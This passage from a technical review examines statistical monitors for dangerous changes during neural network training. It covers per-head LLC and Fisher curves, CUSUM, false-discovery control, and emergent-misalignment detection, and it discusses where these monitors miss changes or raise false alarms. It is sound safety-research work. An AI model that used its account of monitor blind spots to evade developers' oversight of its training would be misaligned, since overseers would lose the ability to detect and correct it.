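| Misfit above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| Misfit above 10 times its baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| Misfit above 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

As in the worked example, precision changes much less than the other two quantities. Going from the strictest rule to the loosest raises detection from 40% to 100% and more than triples the number of runs to review, but lowers precision only from 40% to 31%. There were only five grokking runs, so one different result would noticeably change these figures. On another set of runs, the middle rule detected no grokking and gave no false alarms, so its threshold doesn't carry over reliably even within the same task.

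A monitor can also miss most of the changes it is meant to detect and still raise false alarms. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained image networks on synthetic pictures so that the correct description of each was known. In many runs, the networks abruptly lost part of what they had learned. Kakati applied three standard detection methods to a large set of signals that don't use the correct descriptions. The best combinations of method and signal raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of the 26 runs that declined. They also raised an alarm in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs that didn't.

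Even these results are probably too favorable, since Kakati picked the best combinations after seeing how all of them performed. One measurement, set up by mistake, did far better, giving timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and at most one false alarm in 13 runs. It worked because it separated one of the factors used to generate the pictures from the others. Nobody would know those factors in ordinary training, but the result shows that a measurement aimed at the right part of the problem can improve both detection and precision.

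The lowest measured rates come from a monitor designed specifically for emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked this in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They measured how far each model's internal activity moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, then used the movement to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate was above 6%.

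The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five were in runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been early warnings. In another test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on harmful and harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training moved the models up to 72% as far as in the dangerous runs, yet the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints. This is good evidence that a monitor can avoid flagging many benign changes if it measures something closely related to the danger.

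This monitor's precision depends heavily on how common dangerous checkpoints are. In the main test, 213 of its 218 alarms were correct, but nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. If the error rates stayed the same and only one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct. A false-alarm rate of 2% per checkpoint would also mean about two false alarms in a safe run with 100 checkpoints.

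In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor gave its first alarm at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four. The monitor also needs examples of the danger for calibration. Withholding three datasets of harmful advice raised the miss rate to 7.6%, and withholding a dataset about extreme sports raised it to 68%.

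## Ways to measure finely without an alarm for every change

A stricter threshold still leaves most of the alarms caused by harmless changes, so a per-head monitor needs other ways to keep them from reaching a reviewer. It could raise a single alarm for heads that change together, or ignore changes that also happened in earlier harmless runs. It could also measure the heads only on text related to a feared behaviour, or combine evidence across heads and checkpoints before raising an alarm. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on the LLC curves of attention heads, so the support for each comes from calculation and from studies with other aims.

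### One alarm for a group of heads

The simplest way to group heads is to average their curves and test only the average. This works well when the whole group changes, but it can easily miss a change in one head. Suppose one of the six second-layer multigram heads rises by 4 standard errors while the other five don't change. If the errors are independent, the group average rises by only 1.6 of its own standard errors. With five groups and the same overall noise-alarm rate as before, the monitor would detect the change 11% of the time, compared with 78% for sixteen separate tests.

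A monitor could instead test every head separately and merge the alarms afterwards. Detection stays at 78%, but a dangerous change in one head may be merged into the same alarm as harmless changes in neighbouring heads. A reviewer who recognises the harmless changes might not check the rest.

Comparing each head with the average of the other five avoids some of this, because any rise or estimation error shared by all six cancels out. A rise of 4 in a single head still sets off an alarm 66% of the time. But the monitor also gives a benign alarm whenever similar heads change at different times, as the two induction heads did.

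All of these methods can be used during training only if the groups are already known. Wang and colleagues found their groups by clustering complete curves, and the heads look much alike early in training, so a monitor would have to use groups from an earlier run.

Grouping also depends on what the monitor measures. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured the Fisher trace of all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 attention heads and 16 blocks that process each position separately) at 154 checkpoints, while the model predicted closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. A component's Fisher trace is the total curvature of the model's predictions with respect to that component's weights. The 144 curves had a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.91, so a monitor that grouped components by these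 curves might find little more than one group.

Two other measurements varied more from component to component. One is a soft count of the directions in which the component's weights are tightly constrained. An LLC estimate reduces to this count when the loss is quadratic and the sampling strongly favours low loss. The other, the gain Fisher, measures how sharply the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Ji and colleagues compared changes in each measurement between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in how much the predictions depended on the component, which they measured by setting its output to zero. They adjusted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

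| Measurement | Median correlation with the component's own effect | Median correlation with the typical effect across all components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace follows the whole model about as well as it follows the component. The gain Fisher is far more specific, although part of its agreement is unsurprising, since rescaling an output and removing it are similar operations. Among the 26 components that Ji and colleagues had identified as the bracket-matching circuit, the count's correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09. They explain that these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which adds nothing to the count. A safety monitor based on the count could therefore miss an existing dangerous circuit becoming more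 powerful.

Ji and colleagues also measured where changes in the Fisher trace came from, by building hybrid networks with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. For the 33 components they tested, only 21% of the change came from the component's own weights, while 35% came from weights that affect its input and the remaining 44% came mainly from later layers. This is direct evidence in a real language model that a component's curve can move because of changes elsewhere. It supports merging alarms, but it also means that the cause of an alarm may lie outside the component that raised it.

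### Comparison with earlier harmless runs

Most networks of the same design probably go through many of the same harmless changes. A monitor could use earlier runs to build a timetable of these changes and raise an alarm only when a head departs from it:

1. Train several networks that people have examined and judged harmless, and measure every head in each.
2. For each type of head, record the average curve and how much it varies between runs.
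3. In the new run, match each head to a type.
4. Raise an alarm if a head moves too far from the curve for its type, or if it matches none.

Head clusters transferred to three new seeds, which suggests that such a timetable is possible. But a second induction head would look like a departure if the reference runs had only one, and a head assigned to the wrong type would be compared with the wrong curve.

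Small differences between runs also cause false alarms, as Wang found when the monitor in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* flagged all three healthy branches. One can instead compare the shapes of curves and ignore their heights. Wang and colleagues report that the clustering algorithm that does this transferred better to new seeds than their others. Another of their algorithms stretches the time axis so that similar curves line up even if one runs late. With these tolerances, however, the monitor would no longer flag a head whose curve had the usual shape at an unusual height, or one that developed much earlier than normal.

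The hardest problem is the number of reference runs. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a head's value is higher or lower than in all $N$ reference runs. If the new run is harmless and no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$ values, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{2}{N+1}.$$

With four reference runs, the chance of a false alarm is 40% for one head at one checkpoint. Getting it down to 1% takes 199 runs. Fewer runs are needed if we assume that the values follow a normal distribution, but the spread between runs is hard to estimate from a small sample. For a 1% false-alarm rate, a head would have to be 6.5 standard deviations from the average of four runs, or 3.4 from the average of ten. If the average and the spread were known exactly, 2.6 would be enough.

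*Start Making Sense(s)* notes that Pythia models come with checkpoints from nine training runs with other random seeds, in addition to the main release. Training more takes a lot of compute. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* reports 320 A100 GPU hours to train a Pythia model with 14 million weights and 5,700 hours for one with a billion. Ten runs of the larger model would take 57,000 hours, and 199 would take more than a million. The 3-million-weight model takes about six hours to train, so 199 runs would take only about 1,200 hours.

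Developers of the largest models are unlikely to train one ten times just to calibrate a monitor. They could use a timetable from smaller models, but nobody has shown that the timing of changes in individual heads carries over between model sizes. A monitor that uses a timetable would also count anything that happened in the reference runs as normal, so it would raise no alarm for a dangerous change that occurred in all of them without anyone noticing.

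### Choosing the text

Computing the refined LLC on text related to a feared behaviour should make the relevant heads stand out and make the values of other heads change less. Computing it on GitHub code made the two induction heads stand out, whereas their values on ordinary text were almost equal.

Precision could improve a lot. In the worked example, sixteen heads produced 48 benign alarms per run. If only a quarter of the benign changes were visible on the chosen text, and the dangerous change stayed as visible, precision would rise from 1.6% to 6.3%. But detection could also fall if the text left out the dangerous behaviour.

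Wang and colleagues chose code because they already understood induction and knew that code is repetitive. There may be no equally obvious choice of text for a behaviour like deception. A refined LLC on stories about liars would measure how the weights support predicting those stories, and a model can get better at that without becoming more inclined to lie. Even when researchers understand a behaviour, it can be hard to find text that represents it well. Ji and colleagues ranked the components of Pythia-1B at its final checkpoint by their LLC estimates and by the effect of disabling them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

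Using other text also makes the estimate less secure, because the checkpoint is even less likely to be at a minimum of the loss. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the loss with the divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after a change $u$ to one component's weights:

$$K(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{w^*+u}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

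This is zero when $u = 0$ and never negative, so every checkpoint is at a minimum for any text. The result describes how tightly the weights fix the model's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are good. That may be acceptable or even preferable for a monitor.

Someone who doesn't know which behaviour to worry about could measure on many kinds of text at once. Refined LLCs need separate sampling chains for each kind, so adding a second roughly doubles the computation. Susceptibilities scale better, because researchers can reuse the same sampled weights to calculate a head's response to any number of tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* computes them for 780,000 tokens in context from thirteen kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. But monitoring sixteen heads on thirteen kinds of text would produce 208 curves to test, which brings back the problem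 that choosing the text was supposed to reduce.

### Adding up evidence over time

The monitor considered so far tests each checkpoint separately, so it doesn't use the evidence that accumulates when a small change persists. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds the deviations together. For example, Wang's monitor keeps a running sum and subtracts 0.5 at each step. If a head's score stays at 1, the sum grows by 0.5 at every checkpoint and reaches a threshold of 5 after ten checkpoints.

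Statisticians usually describe false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of checkpoints before the first alarm when nothing has changed. For independent Gaussian errors and a threshold of 5, it is about 940 checkpoints, which gives roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in a run with 100 checkpoints. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length, provided the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. This is a classical result in the theory that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reviews.

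With sixteen independent curves, the average time to the first noise alarm drops to about 940/16, or 59 checkpoints, unless the threshold is raised. The table shows the threshold needed to keep the whole monitor's average run length at 940, and how long the monitor then takes on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard error in one curve.

| Number of curves | CUSUM threshold | Delay with CUSUM, in checkpoints | Delay when testing each checkpoint separately |
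| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10 | 52 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 16 | about 420 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 24 | about 11,000 |

When a change is small and lasting, CUSUM works far better with more curves than testing each checkpoint separately. For a sudden rise of 4 in a single curve, separate tests are slightly faster. Even the shorter delays may be too long for some purposes. If the 50,000-step language model had 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, a delay of 16 checkpoints would be 8,000 steps, four times the length of LM3.

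### Combining many heads

Running a separate CUSUM for each head works best when only one head changes. In *Efficient Scalable Schemes for Monitoring a Large Number of Data Streams* (2010), Yajun Mei proposed adding the running sums of all the streams (here, one per head) and raising an alarm when the total is too high. This detects a change that affects several heads weakly. Each running sum keeps its own starting point, so the heads needn't change at the same time. This suits a circuit that forms gradually.

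The total also includes the heads that haven't changed. With Wang's formula, each of these has a running sum of about 0.5 on average, so a thousand of them contribute about 500. The total would normally fluctuate by around 30, which is enough to hide a single head whose sum had reached 12.

Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, deal with this by assuming that only a fraction $p$ of the streams will change. For each possible starting time of the change, they add up a stream's deviations since then and divide by the square root of the number of observations, which gives a score $U_i$. They count negative scores as zero, then compute

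$$\sum_i \log\left(1-p+p\,e^{U_i^2/2}\right)$$

and use the starting time that gives the largest total. With $p = 1$, each stream simply adds $U_i^2/2$, so sixteen heads with scores of 1 would count as much as one head with a score of 4. Both give 8. With $p = 1/16$, the sixteen small scores give only 0.6 in total, while the single large one gives 5.2. The formula nearly ignores scores that look like noise but can still add up moderate ones from several heads. However, it assumes that the affected streams all change at the same moment, so it is less suited than Mei's method to heads that change one after another.

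These methods produce one alarm for the whole network. Another approach keeps a separate alarm for each head and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For a single checkpoint, the standard procedure calculates each head's p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme if nothing had changed, and sorts the sixteen p-values from smallest to largest. To limit the false discovery rate to 10%, it flags the heads with the $k$ smallest p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.1k/16$. If only one head is flagged, its p-value must be at most 0.00625, but the threshold is higher when several heads have small p-values.

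Online versions of false-discovery control handle tests that arrive over time. The monitor starts with a certain amount of permitted error, uses some on each test, and regains some whenever it raises an alarm. Researchers have also adapted false-discovery control to change detection, as in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025).

The false discovery rate counts only noise alarms as false, so limiting it does not ensure the precision that a safety monitor needs. A benign transition is a real change, so the procedure treats detecting one as a success and allows more alarms afterwards. In a run with 48 benign alarms, a 10% limit would permit about five noise alarms as well. The limit also gives little protection in a run where nothing changes. Every alarm is then false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of raising any alarm, which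 approaches 100% over a long enough run for any monitor with a finite average run length.

To count benign transitions as false alarms, researchers would have to make the monitor test whether a head has departed from its usual course in harmless runs, rather than whether it has changed. Sequential detection can't provide that usual course, so it can complement a timetable but not replace one.

### Where training curves break the assumptions

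The standard theory assumes a steady level before the change, which head curves don't have. If a curve drifts upwards from a fixed baseline by a tenth of a standard error per checkpoint, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 will raise an alarm after about 15 checkpoints, even without a transition. Predicting each value from the recent trend removes the drift, but the prediction also soon adjusts to a lasting change, so the deviations return to zero before the CUSUM can add them up.

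Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are also probably correlated, especially when the estimates share a random seed. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints and fades geometrically with distance, the average run length for a threshold of 5 falls from 940 checkpoints to a few dozen.

Errors shared between heads cause a similar problem for methods that add heads together. If the errors of every pair of heads have a correlation of 0.5, the error in a sixteen-head total is nearly twelve times that of one head, compared with four times if the errors are independent. A threshold set for independent errors would then produce many more noise alarms. Setting thresholds on real harmless runs would account for these effects, but this again requires reference runs.

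### What the measurements cost

Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 A100 GPU hours to measure the main whole-network LLC series, more than thirty times the six hours it took to train the 3-million-weight model. The step counts are consistent with this. Training took 50,000 steps, while running 20 chains of 200 steps at a checkpoint every 100 training steps took 2 million sampling steps. Each additional run took about 1.5 TPU hours to train and about 2 TPU hours to measure, so even this lighter measurement more than doubled the total.

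Head measurements need more steps. Four chains of 200 steps for each of sixteen heads come to 12,800 steps per checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints, that is about 26 times the number of training steps, and measuring the heads on code as well would double it. The same settings for the 128 heads of Pythia-1B at its 154 checkpoints would take about 110 times as many steps as training. If each sampling step used as much compute as a training step, that would be around 630,000 A100 hours. Smaller batches would reduce the compute but add noise.

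*Understanding AI from the Inside* says researchers have so far demonstrated refined LLCs only on toy models. Ji and colleagues' work on Pythia-1B comes closest to an exception, and it suggests that computing time isn't the only obstacle. They found that sampling with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples mostly reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss.

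For measurements throughout training, they therefore calculated the curvature directly, using short bracket strings. Each component at each checkpoint took 128 Hessian–vector products, each of which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. This replaced the 800 sampling steps that Wang and colleagues used for a head. Within the region where predictions barely changed, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. But the count of constrained directions kept growing as they adjusted the sampling temperature. Anyone using this count to monitor training would have to fix the temperature by convention, and the dates of peaks and troughs might depend on that choice.

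A monitor could use less compute by screening all the heads with a quick test and running the slower measurements only on those whose results change. Disabling each head in turn takes one extra run of the model per head on each batch of text, with no sampling. The gain Fisher takes about two. Wang and colleagues found that disabling heads generally took less compute than estimating their LLCs and showed more clearly that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training. But induction head 1:6 and the current-token head stood out less clearly than they did in the LLC curves. This screening would also miss any change that affected a head's LLC before it affected the model's predictions, and those changes could give the earliest warning.
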